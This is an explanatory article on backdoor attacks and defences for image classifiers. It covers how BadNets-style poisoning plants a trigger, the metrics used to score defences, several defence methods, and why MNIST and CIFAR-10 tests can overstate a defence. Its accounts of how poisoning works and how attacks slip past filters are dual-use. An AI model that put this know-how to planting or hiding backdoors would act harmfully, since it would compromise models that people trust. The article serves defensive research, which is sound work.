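# Testing backdoor defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the problem of adaptive attackers

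## What a backdoor is and how a defence against it is scored

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. When an input carries the trigger, a pattern or change chosen by the attacker, the model gives the output the attacker wants. On all other inputs it behaves normally. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label ordinary photographs correctly but label any photograph with a small white square in one corner as an airplane. Here "airplane" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered images to receive. The usual tests will not reveal the backdoor because the test images do not contain the white square.

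The first backdoor attacks on neural networks appeared in 2017 and the first defences in 2018. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate these defences, covers 183 defence papers. Most of those papers report experiments on at least one of two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### The BadNets attack on MNIST

Much of the later work starts from an attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated on handwritten digits in *BadNets*. In their scenario, a user who lacks the computing power to train a neural network hands the job to an outside company. The user specifies the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers), and the trainer sends back the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Because the user does not fully trust the trainer, they measure the network's accuracy on labelled images they have held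 back, and accept the network only if it reaches an agreed level. A malicious trainer therefore has to pass this check and also make the network misread inputs that carry the trigger. The trainer has to put the backdoor in the weights, because the user would notice if a separate trigger detector were added to the architecture.

The network in this experiment had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, a standard design for the task. Without a backdoor, it classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image or a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues first checked that this corner is always dark in the ordinary images, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor.

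Gu and colleagues then copied a random sample of training images, stamped the trigger on each copy and gave it a false label. They added the copies to the training set alongside the originals. If the attacker wants stamped 1s to be classified as 5s, for example, the training set now contains many 1s labelled 1, and some that look the same except for a bright corner, labelled 5. A network can fit both groups only by using the corner. They trained the network on this enlarged set. In some runs they had to adjust settings such as the step size before training would converge, which a malicious trainer is also free to do.

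The network is tested on ordinary test digits and on test digits stamped with the trigger. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues first tried a "single target" attack, which aims to make the network label stamped images of one digit as one other digit. Across all 90 possible pairs, the error on ordinary digits was between 0.45% and 0.67%, against 0.5% for the honest network. On stamped digits, they counted an error whenever the network failed to give the attacker's label, and the highest error was 0.09%, for 1s that should become 5s. In a more demanding "all-to-all" attack, the network should label every stamped digit as the next digit up. The backdoored network had an average error of 0.48% on ordinary digits, slightly below the honest network's 0.50%, and failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of stamped digits.

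The user's accuracy check does not reveal the backdoor in such a network. Gu and colleagues did find traces of it inside the network, where some filters in the first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger. They also tested training sets in which stamped images made up 10%, 33% or 50% of the data. A larger share of stamped images made the backdoor more reliable and the network slightly worse on ordinary digits, but 10% was enough for the attack to succeed.

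Gu and colleagues described MNIST as a "toy" benchmark and used it to learn how the attack behaves. They then moved on to traffic signs, where their backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs.

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned images carry false labels. Someone looking through the training set could in principle notice a 1 labelled 5. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct because the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. The attacker typically also distorts those images so that the network relies on the trigger to recognise them.

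### The two datasets

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges write in *The MNIST Database* that they assembled it from two collections of the US standards agency NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. NIST had intended the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing, but the employees wrote far more legibly, so the test digits were harder to recognise than the training digits. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two sources in equal parts and made sure no writer appeared in both the training set and the test set.

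Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstruct the history of MNIST in *Cold Case* and report that the dataset was ready by the summer of 1994. The test set originally had 60,000 images as well. Its creators cut it to 10,000, possibly because computers were slow, and the other 50,000 were then lost. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the lost images to find out whether 25 years of testing on the same 10,000 had made published scores too optimistic. The effect was small: a standard network misread 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the rebuilt ones, and comparisons between methods mostly gave the same results.

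CIFAR-10 is the newer and harder of the two. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that do not overlap: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) reports exactly 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class, for totals of 50,000 and 10,000. The images come from a collection of 80 million tiny images that groups at MIT and New York University gathered from the web by typing English nouns into search engines. A search term is a very unreliable guide to what a picture shows, and *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) presented CIFAR-10 as a subset with labels that researchers could trust. With three colour values per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

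### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

Almost every result in this field comes down to three quantities. Let N be the number of training examples and M the number that the attacker has altered. Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to a test image x, y the true label, T(x) the same image with the trigger added, and t the target class. Then:

Poisoning rate = M / N

Clean accuracy = (test images with f(x) = y) / (all test images)

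Attack success rate (ASR) = (test images with y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t) / (test images with y ≠ t)

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran a BadNets-style attack on CIFAR-10 in which 150 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. This poisoning rate of 0.3% is far below the 10% in the original MNIST demonstration, but the ASR was still 99.9%. Clean accuracy was 91.5%, against 92.0% for a network trained without poison.

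To compute this kind of ASR with "airplane" as the target, the tester removes the 1,000 airplane images from the 10,000 test images, stamps the trigger on the remaining 9,000 and counts how many the model classifies as airplanes. If the count is 8,991, the ASR is 8,991 / 9,000 = 99.9%.

The airplane images must be excluded because a model that labels an airplane as an airplane is correct, with or without the trigger. Suppose a model with no backdoor ignores the trigger, is 92% accurate in every class, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels. It mislabels 720 of the 9,000 other images, 80 of them as airplanes, so its ASR is 80 / 9,000, or about 0.9%. If the airplane images were included, its 920 correct airplane labels would also count as successful attacks, and its ASR would be 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%.

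Not all papers define ASR the same way. Qi and colleagues count triggered images that the model "mispredicts" to the target class, which excludes images that already belong to that class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), covers the whole test set. A reader comparing an ASR of 10% in one paper with 1% in another should first check which definition each paper uses. The example also shows that a successful defence on CIFAR-10 will not usually bring the ASR to zero, since ordinary mistakes alone account for roughly 1%.

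The same number of poisoned images can give different poisoning rates, depending on whether they replace clean images or are added to the training set. An attacker who stamps 6,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images in place has poisoned 10% of the set. An attacker who adds 6,000 stamped copies, as in BadNets, has poisoned 9.1% of a set that now holds 66,000 images. The difference is minor here but grows with the amount of poison. If the attacker adds 60,000 copies, they equal 100% of the original set but make up 50% of the enlarged one.

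### What the attacker controls and when the defender can act

These numbers are hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what the attacker and the defender know, control and want. The weakest attacker usually considered controls only data. Qi and colleagues study this case, in which the attacker alters a small part of the training set and the victim then trains a model from scratch, without the attacker being able to interfere. This could happen when somebody downloads a dataset from an untrusted source, or when a company collects images from public places where an attacker has put stickers on stop signs.

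An attacker who runs the training has far more freedom. In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, the trainer may add data, change the settings of the learning algorithm or write the weights by hand. Their MNIST attack did little beyond poisoning the images, so later researchers can run essentially the same attack by changing only the data. Other attackers tamper only with the finished model, for instance by editing the weights of a model that people download from a public repository. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks that flip individual bits in the memory of the device running the model. Cleaning the training data doesn't protect against such tampering, because the data may never have been poisoned.

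Defenders differ just as much in what they can access. Some have the training data and run the training themselves, while others can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Abad and colleagues note that researchers typically assume the defender has a small set of images known to be clean.

A defence can act before training, by cleaning the dataset or choosing a safer setup; during training, by changing the learning procedure so that the model does not learn the backdoor; or after training, by examining or repairing the finished model. In the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% of defences act after training and 33% during it. Few act before training or combine stages. Abad and colleagues think researchers are neglecting the stages at which a defence could do the most good, because a defender who waits for the finished model has to assume that the attack has already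 succeeded. The stages can overlap. Several well-known filters for training data, including those that Qi and colleagues tested, first train a model on the suspect data, use it to pick out the poisoned images, and then train a second model on the rest.

### Finding poison, finding a backdoored model and removing a backdoor

Defences also have different goals, and a good score on one does not imply a good score on another. Some defences try to find and remove the poisoned images in the training set. Qi and colleagues score these by the elimination rate, the share of poisoned images caught, and the sacrifice rate, the share of clean images discarded by mistake. The elimination rate can mislead on its own. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, a filter caught 62.9% of the 150 poisoned images, but the 56 or so it missed were enough to give the retrained model an ASR of 96.4%, almost the same as without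 any defence.

A defence that looks for backdoored models classifies each whole model as clean or backdoored, so the tester needs a collection of both kinds to measure how often the classification is right. The owner of a model that fails the test can discard it or try to remove the backdoor, for example by training the model further on clean data or deleting suspicious neurons. The natural scores for removal are the repaired model's ASR and clean accuracy.

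Clean accuracy and ASR should be read together, because a low ASR is easy to get on its own. If the target class is "airplane", a "defence" that replaces the network with one that labels every image "cat" has an ASR of 0%. Its clean accuracy is only 10%, since 1,000 of the 10,000 test images show cats. Real defences are less extreme, but heavy pruning or retraining can also damage a network, and the ASR may then fall partly because the network has become worse at recognising anything, including the trigger. High clean accuracy is not evidence of safety either, since the undefended CIFAR-10 network above scored 91.5%.

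A defence can also make a model worse for users who were never under attack. When Qi and colleagues ran one popular filter, Spectral Signatures, on a CIFAR-10 training set with no poison in it, the filter discarded 15.0% of the images, and the retrained model's accuracy was 90.9% instead of 92.0%. Abad and colleagues found that papers often do not report how a defence behaves when there is no attack, although a defender rarely knows in advance whether there is one.

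All of these scores also depend on which attack the tester chose. A fixed attack is designed without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it, within the limits of the threat model. The original BadNets attack predates the defences that researchers now test with it, so a defence that reduces its ASR to near 1% has done so against a fixed attack.

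## Why researchers test on MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST and CIFAR-10 were already old when someone first planted a backdoor in a neural network, but researchers still use them first. The survey by Abad and colleagues gives the fullest count of how often they do so.

### What the survey counted

Abad and colleagues reviewed the backdoor-defence papers from 2018 to 2025 at nine leading conferences, four in computer security (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five in AI (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI). They found 133 papers at the AI conferences and 48 at the security ones. They added two from elsewhere, on the defences STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because researchers often compare their own defences with these, for a total of 183.

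Researchers tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-10 far more often. They tested only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common number of datasets was three, and researchers rarely used more than six. They typically tried between one and five attacks, and rarely included clean-label attacks. The two most common attacks, both from 2017, were BadNets and Blended, which lays a faint image over the whole picture.

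Most of the papers published since the start of 2023 still use MNIST or CIFAR-10. More than 73% of all 183 papers, or at least 134, used at least one of these datasets. Only 48 of the 183 appeared before 2023, so at least 86 of the 135 newer papers, or 64%, must be among those 134.

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers they surveyed considered an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). This seems to contradict their introduction, where they write that researchers "almost never" test defences this way.

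The survey's conclusion has a similar slip. According to the introduction, 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the conclusion describes them as tested "only" on those datasets. Papers usually use three datasets, at least one of which must be something other than MNIST or CIFAR-10. For example, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images for its main comparison of eleven defences, and has further results on ImageNet-1K in an appendix. It would count towards both the 73% and the 20% in a survey like this one.

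A count of papers also can't show how good the tests were. A paper counts towards the 58% whether the researchers spent an afternoon on a weak adaptive attack or months trying to break the defence. Abad and colleagues caution that considering an adaptive attacker is not enough to show that a defence works. The dataset figures have the same limit, since a CIFAR-10 experiment may be a paper's only evidence or a quick check before a larger study. The 183 papers also include defences for text and other kinds of data, which nobody would expect to be tested on ImageNet-1K. If the 73% is a share of all 183, the share among image defences must be higher.

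Researchers also use MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test defences against other attacks. In federated learning, many devices or organisations (the "clients") train a shared model without pooling their data, and a central server combines their updates. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on protecting such systems from clients that send corrupted updates. About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, and about 40% used simple attacks, such as flipping labels. The abstract says the 30% used MNIST "solely", while the body says only that it was the most common dataset. A later survey of the field, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), still describes CIFAR-10 and MNIST as "foundational".

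### Ground truth, comparison and cost

One good reason to start with small datasets is that the tester knows the right answers. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows which images carry the trigger and which label the attacker wants, and so can count exactly how many poisoned images a filter missed. This is true of any dataset the researcher poisons, but it works best when nearly all the original labels are correct. In that case, if a filter flags an image the researcher did not poison, the flag is probably a false alarm rather than a sign of an existing labelling mistake.

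Using these datasets also makes it easier to compare a new defence with earlier work. Researchers usually test it alongside five or six older defences, most of which already have published CIFAR-10 results. They can first check that they reproduce those results and then see whether the new defence does better. The comparison is only fair if the attack, the poisoning rate and the network also match.

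Public code is another reason to stay with MNIST and CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues found code for about 80% of the papers, but the original researchers had mostly chosen the settings by trial and error, with no clear rule for choosing them on new data. Researchers who use the original dataset don't have to tune everything again. The code also may not run on other data. For example, Abad and colleagues could not apply one defence, Unicorn, to MNIST without modifying it, because it requires colour images.

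The strongest practical reason is cost. Abad and colleagues also ran experiments of their own, on MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Their 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing:

170 days × 24 hours / 2,798 runs ≈ 1.5 hours per run

At an hour and a half per run, testing one defence against five attacks at four poisoning rates takes 20 runs, or 30 hours. Training also involves chance, so the researcher should repeat each run, and doing each one ten times brings the total to 200 runs and 12.5 days. Testing six older defences in the same way raises the total to 1,400 runs and 87.5 days, all for a single type of network.

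Working with large images takes more compute than this average. The average mixes MNIST with ImageNet-1K and leaves out failed attempts, preparation, and the many ImageNet-1K runs that hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours. In all, the study used up a full year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

Training on CIFAR-10 takes far less time. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, puts a standard training run of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, at about five minutes. At that speed, 1,400 runs take just under five days. Jordan's own method is faster still. These times are for training an ordinary network, and a defence adds further computation. Fast training matters most for testing defences that look for backdoored models. At five minutes each, training 100 clean and 100 backdoored networks takes about 17 hours.

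Cheap runs also make it possible to measure small differences. Jordan considers a change that raises average accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, when accuracy typically varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.14 points. The number of runs needed to confirm the gain at the usual 5% significance level is

N = (1.645 × 0.14 / 0.02)² ≈ 133

These would take about 11 hours with the standard method and 7.3 minutes with Jordan's. Few researchers could afford 133 repeats on ImageNet-1K.

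Computing time therefore explains why researchers run their full set of tests on CIFAR-10, but it is a weaker reason for testing on nothing larger. Even at ten hours each, 20 runs on a harder dataset would take a little over eight days on one machine.

### High accuracy, wrong labels and duplicate images

The first objection to the two datasets is that they have become too easy. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the best models classify all but a few pathological MNIST test digits correctly. CIFAR-10 leaves a little more room for improvement, but Jordan trains a network to 96% accuracy on it in 46 seconds, and he cites human accuracy of about 94%.

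This makes it hard to compare how much defences reduce clean accuracy. If two defences leave an MNIST network with accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%, the difference is ten images out of 10,000. The standard error of each accuracy, from the choice of test images alone, is about √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or 0.1 percentage points, so a gap of this size is weak evidence that one defence does less damage. A defence that greatly reduces accuracy on a difficult task may barely reduce it on MNIST, because the images are easy enough that even a damaged network can classify most of them correctly.

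When the gaps are this small, mistakes in the test set could matter too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find test images whose labels looked wrong, then showed each one to five crowd workers. The paper counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. By this standard, 15 of the 10,000 test images in MNIST (0.15%) and 54 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10 (0.54%) have wrong labels. The true numbers may be higher, since the workers only saw images the algorithm had flagged. For 32 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, the workers could not agree on any answer.

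So few label errors can hardly change a comparison between defences, because every defence is tested on the same 54 mislabelled images, which can shift clean accuracy by at most 0.54 points. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the ranking of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks unchanged, although a smaller network would have scored higher than a larger one if wrong labels had been about five percentage points more common. Switching to ImageNet-1K would not solve the problem, because the same procedure found errors in 5.8% of its validation images.

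Wrong labels could matter more in the training set, which Northcutt and colleagues did not check for CIFAR-10. If the error rate there were also 0.54%, 270 of the 50,000 images would be naturally mislabelled, more than the 150 poisoned images that were enough for Qi and colleagues' attack. A filter that looks for images that don't fit their label would also flag some of the naturally mislabelled ones. The tester would record them as false alarms, even though removing them might improve the model.

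CIFAR-10 also contains near-duplicates, such as the same photograph with shifted colours or a slightly different crop. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, matched each test image with the most similar training image, and an annotator inspected the closest pairs. They found 286 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set and another 39 duplicates within the test set, in total 3.25% of the test set. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports a much higher count, about 800 images (8%), because it treats any two images of the same object in the same pose as duplicates.

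A network can classify these test images correctly by memorising their duplicates in the training set. Barz and Denzler trained a network that misclassified 5.3% of the whole test set but none of the images with a duplicate in the training set. When they replaced those images with new ones, the error of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points. Only two of the six swapped ranks, and their errors had originally differed by 0.01 points.

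The effect on backdoor tests should be smaller still. Duplicates could inflate the ASR if the attacker poisoned the training duplicate of a test image, since the network might then memorise that image as well as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, an attacker who picks images at random would poison the duplicates of about 29 of the 10,000 test images. At the 0.3% rate that Qi and colleagues used, the expected number is below one.

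### Ten classes and small images

The small number of classes in these datasets probably distorts tests of defences more than their best-documented flaws, wrong labels and duplicates, because it changes which attacks are possible. A clean-label attacker can only alter images of the target class. On CIFAR-10, these make up 10% of the training set, so altering half of them poisons 5% of the data. Abad and colleagues point out that poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100 affects only 1% of the data. For ImageNet-1K, the figure is about 0.1%. A defence tested on CIFAR-10 may therefore stop a 5% clean-label attack that would be impossible on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K.

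Having few classes also hides how much computation some defences would need on larger datasets. A defence that searches for a trigger separately for every possible target class needs ten searches on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-1K. Each search is also easier on CIFAR-10, where an image has only 3,072 numbers, compared with 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet-1K. A trigger of 3 by 3 pixels covers nearly 1% of the smaller image and about 0.02% of the larger one.

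Another problem with MNIST is that some newer attacks barely work on it. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, two of the five attacks had an ASR below 6% on MNIST with no defence in place. A low ASR after applying a defence against these attacks would not show that the defence worked.

Federated learning provides the clearest evidence that testing only on easy data can make a defence look more effective than it is. Khan and colleagues tested a defence called Trimmed Mean. For each number in the clients' updates, the server discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. They let 20% of the clients send malicious updates designed to ruin the model's accuracy on all inputs. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

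This was not a backdoor attack. Khan and colleagues also used a different network for each dataset, so the images may not account for the whole gap. Still, the weakness showed up on CIFAR-10, which is a reason not to treat MNIST and CIFAR-10 as interchangeable.

Khan and colleagues also tested FLDetector, a defence that tries to identify the malicious clients. It caught all of them on MNIST and none on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes where each client holds one writer's characters. Their explanation is that honest clients send very similar updates when the data is simple, so a malicious update stands out. When the honest updates vary more, a malicious one can be harder to detect. Many backdoor defences also rely on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones, so more varied data could weaken these defences in the same way.

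## How defences work and what they score against known attacks

A defence has to exploit some difference that a backdoor leaves behind. The difference might be in the latent representations of the training images, the size of the change needed to alter the network's prediction for an input, which neurons respond to clean images, or how quickly the network learns each image. Each defence in this section relies on one of these differences, and an attack that doesn't leave that difference can get past it.

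### Filtering the training data by latent representation

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering are designed to remove poisoned images from the training set. Both rely on the assumption that a network's latent representation, the vector of numbers it computes for an image in an inner layer, differs between poisoned and clean images with the same label. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues explain why the representations might differ in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). The network labels an ordinary airplane "airplane" because it detects features of an airplane, but gives a stamped cat the same label because it detects features of a cat together with the trigger. This difference may show up in the inner layers.

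Tran and colleagues introduced the other filter in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then examines each label separately. Let R(x₁), ..., R(xₙ) be the latent vectors of the n images with that label.

1. Compute their mean, R̂ = (1/n) Σ R(xᵢ).
2. Subtract the mean from every vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the top singular direction v of the matrix, a vector of length one that points in the direction in which the rows vary most.
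4. Give each image the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows when this works. Suppose ten images are labelled "airplane". Four clean ones have the vector (0, 1), four clean ones have (0, −1), and two poisoned ones have (10, 0). The mean is (2, 0). After subtracting it, the clean vectors are (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the poisoned ones are (8, 0). The squares of the first coordinate add up to 160 and those of the second to 8, so v points along the first coordinate. The clean images score 4 and the poisoned ones score 64, so the filter removes the two poisoned images.

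If the poisoned images are at (1, 0) instead, the sums of squares become 1.6 and 8, and v points along the second coordinate, where only the clean images vary. The clean images score 1 and the poisoned ones 0, so the filter would throw out clean images and keep all the poison. The method therefore needs the difference between the two groups to be large compared with the ordinary variation among airplanes.

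The strength of the signal also depends on the number of poisoned images. If they make up a share ε of the images with one label, and their average lies a distance d from the clean average, they add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. With 150 stamped images among 5,000 real airplanes, ε(1 − ε) is about 0.028. With 5,000 stamped images it is 0.25, so the same distance adds about nine times as much variance.

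In their experiments, Tran and colleagues often removed all of the poisoned images. The retrained network misclassified triggered test images at a rate within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. But the defender has to decide how many images to remove, and a fixed quota removes clean images when there is no poison, as happened in the test by Qi and colleagues. Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same steps to models of program code.

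Activation Clustering uses the same vectors from the last hidden layer. The defender first reduces them to fewer dimensions, because clustering works poorly on very long vectors. The k-means algorithm then splits the vectors for each label into two groups. It places two centres, then repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearer centre and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the most effective in speed and accuracy.

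As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means returns two groups whether or not the data contains poison. The defender therefore needs a way to tell a real split from an arbitrary one. A common choice is the silhouette score. If a is an image's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to the other group, its score is

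(b − a) / max(a, b)

An image with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75, and one with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2. A high average suggests that the class contains poison, and the defender then discards the smaller group. On CIFAR-10 this last step becomes unreliable at a poisoning rate of 10%, because a dirty-label attacker adds about 5,000 stamped images to a class with 5,000 real ones, and neither group is clearly smaller.

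The groups can also fail to separate. The 2021 overview gives the example of CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger, one of the two triggers in the original BadNets demonstration on MNIST. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested Activation Clustering on the harder case of triggers that exist in a network although nobody planted them. Clean sets and sets with triggered images had overlapping silhouette scores, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean sets. A filter could fail this test and still be useful against planted poison, but the result shows that a high score can occur without any poison.

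### Searching for the trigger with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, examines a trained model and doesn't need the training data. It assumes that the trigger is a shortcut. Getting a clean network to classify every kind of image as an airplane takes a large change to the images, but if the network has a backdoor for "airplane", changing a few pixels is enough. The defender therefore searches for the smallest change that sends many inputs to one class, and repeats this search, called trigger inversion, for every class.

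The search looks for a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern p. Together they change an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each possible target class t, the defender takes a small set of clean images and minimises

average of L(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of the values in m)

Here L is the usual training loss, which is small when the network gives t a high probability, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. Without the penalty, the search could paste a picture of an airplane over every image, which would work on any network.

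The result is one mask size per class, and the defender checks whether any of them is unusually small. Suppose the ten searches on a CIFAR-10 network give these invented sizes: airplane 9, automobile 52, bird 61, cat 47, deer 58, dog 66, frog 55, horse 49, ship 63 and truck 60. The median is 56.5. The distances from the median, in increasing order, are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5, 6.5, 7.5, 9.5, 9.5 and 47.5, and their own median is 5.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data and gives 8.15. The anomaly index of "airplane" is then

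(56.5 − 9) / 8.15 ≈ 5.8

The usual threshold is 2, so the defender concludes that the network has a backdoor with "airplane" as its target. The next smallest mask, for "cat", has an index of 1.2. The test uses medians because a single tiny mask would distort the mean and standard deviation.

If the real trigger covers the whole image, as in the Blended attack, the smallest mask that reproduces it may be large. If the airplane mask had measured 45, its index would have been 1.4 and the network would have passed. In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so no class necessarily stands out.

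Ten classes is also a small sample for an outlier test. If the mask sizes of clean networks followed a bell curve with a known spread, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the average. About 21% of clean networks (1 − 0.977¹⁰) would then have at least one such class.

Once the defender has found a class with a suspiciously small mask, they can also use the recovered pattern to repair the network. They stamp the pattern on clean images, keep the correct labels and train the network a little further, so that it learns to ignore the pattern.

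### Repairing a trained model with clean images

Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without looking for its trigger. It assumes that the backdoor sits in neurons that clean images barely use. Two of its three inventors, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, had also worked on BadNets, where some filters seemed to respond only to the trigger. The defender feeds clean images through the network, records how strongly each neuron in a late layer responds, and deletes neurons, starting with those that respond least, until clean accuracy starts to fall. The defender then trains the remaining network on the clean images to recover the lost accuracy and weaken whatever is left of the backdoor. An attacker who runs the training can make triggered and ordinary images use the same neurons, which leaves few neurons that serve only the backdoor and can be safely pruned.

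Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) keeps all the neurons and changes the weights. The defender makes a copy of the backdoored network and trains the copy on clean images, which weakens its backdoor. This copy is the "teacher". The original network, the "student", then trains on the same clean images with two goals: to classify them correctly and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. The defender measures the second goal with attention maps, which sum the squared activations of a layer at each position in the image. The student minimises

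classification loss + β × (distance between the student's and teacher's attention maps, over several layers)

NAD assumes that the teacher has lost most of the backdoor and that matching its attention removes more of the backdoor than further training alone.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, which proposes a later defence, includes Fine-Pruning and NAD in its comparisons on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a default poisoning rate of 10% and gave both methods clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. With BadNets and no defence, the ASR was 100.00% and clean accuracy was 94.36%. Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR to 1.92% and clean accuracy to 92.72%. NAD reduced the ASR to 1.83% and clean accuracy to 88.83%.

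Fine-Pruning and NAD both did much worse against Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 99.36% without a defence, 50.43% after Fine-Pruning and 32.84% after NAD.

### Changing the training with Anti-Backdoor Learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) acts during training and needs no clean images. It is based on the observation that networks tend to learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. A trigger always looks much the same and always comes with the same label, whereas airplanes come in many shapes, so the poisoned images should reach a low training loss first.

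ABL widens this gap by changing the loss early in training. If ℓ is the ordinary loss on one image and γ is a chosen threshold, the network minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

While ℓ is above γ, this is ordinary training. Once ℓ drops below γ, the sign flips and training pushes the loss up again. The loss on clean images stays around γ, but the network learns the trigger so readily that the loss on poisoned images falls below γ anyway. After this phase, the defender sets aside the images with the lowest loss, typically 1% of the training set, or 500 images on CIFAR-10. The last phase of training minimises the loss on the other images and maximises it on those set aside, which breaks the link between trigger and target class. The defender doesn't have to find every poisoned image, because a few hundred examples of the trigger can be enough for the network to unlearn it.

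In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, ABL beat Fine-Pruning and NAD against BadNets, with an ASR of 0.70% and an accuracy of 90.47%. Against Dynamic, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, ABL barely reduced the ASR, from 95.18% to 94.21%, and accuracy fell from 94.66% to 83.07%. Such triggers are harder to learn, so the assumption behind ABL no longer holds.

ABL can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On clean CIFAR-10 data with a smaller network, it reduced accuracy from 91.19% to 70.35%. ABL always sets some images aside and unlearns them, and when none are poisoned, these are the images the network learned most easily.

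### What BackdoorBench measured

Researchers who propose a defence choose the attacks, the network and the poisoning rate for their own tests, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, put 16 defences and 12 attacks into one codebase and tested them under common conditions. They used five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%), four networks and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the traffic signs of GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They left out MNIST. Every combination would come to

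12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 runs

and the benchmark reports 11,492, about three quarters of them. Some of the others could not exist, such as a clean-label attack on 5% of CIFAR-100, where the target class holds only 1% of the images.

Besides clean accuracy and ASR, Wu and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly. If the attacker's target class is "airplane" and the defended network labels a triggered cat image "dog", the image doesn't count towards ASR, but the trigger has still caused an error, which lowers robust accuracy.

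They also combined ASR and clean accuracy in a single number, the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

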